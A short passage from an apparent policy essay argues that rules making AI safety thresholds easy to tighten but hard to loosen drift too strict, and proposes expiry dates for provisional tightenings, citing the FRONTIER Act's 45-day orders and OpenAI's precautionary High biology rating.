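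A rule that makes tightening easy and loosening hard can also make a trigger too strict. Suppose a trigger is set correctly, but over ten years the evidence wrongly suggests five times that it is 10 per cent too high and five times that it is too low. If officials lower it by 10 per cent each time it seems too high and never raise it, it will end up at 59 per cent of the right level. People who foresee this will resist even justified tightening, because they don't expect it to be reversed.

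An expiry date avoids much of the problem. Officials can tighten a trigger quickly on weak evidence if the new level lapses after a few months unless somebody produces better evidence for it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders similarly lapse after 45 days. Where the possible harm is irreversible, an outside body should instead have to make a fresh decision when the date arrives, and the stricter level should stay in force until it does. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for biology would benefit from such a date, because nobody currently has a deadline for establishing whether the company's models need the rating.
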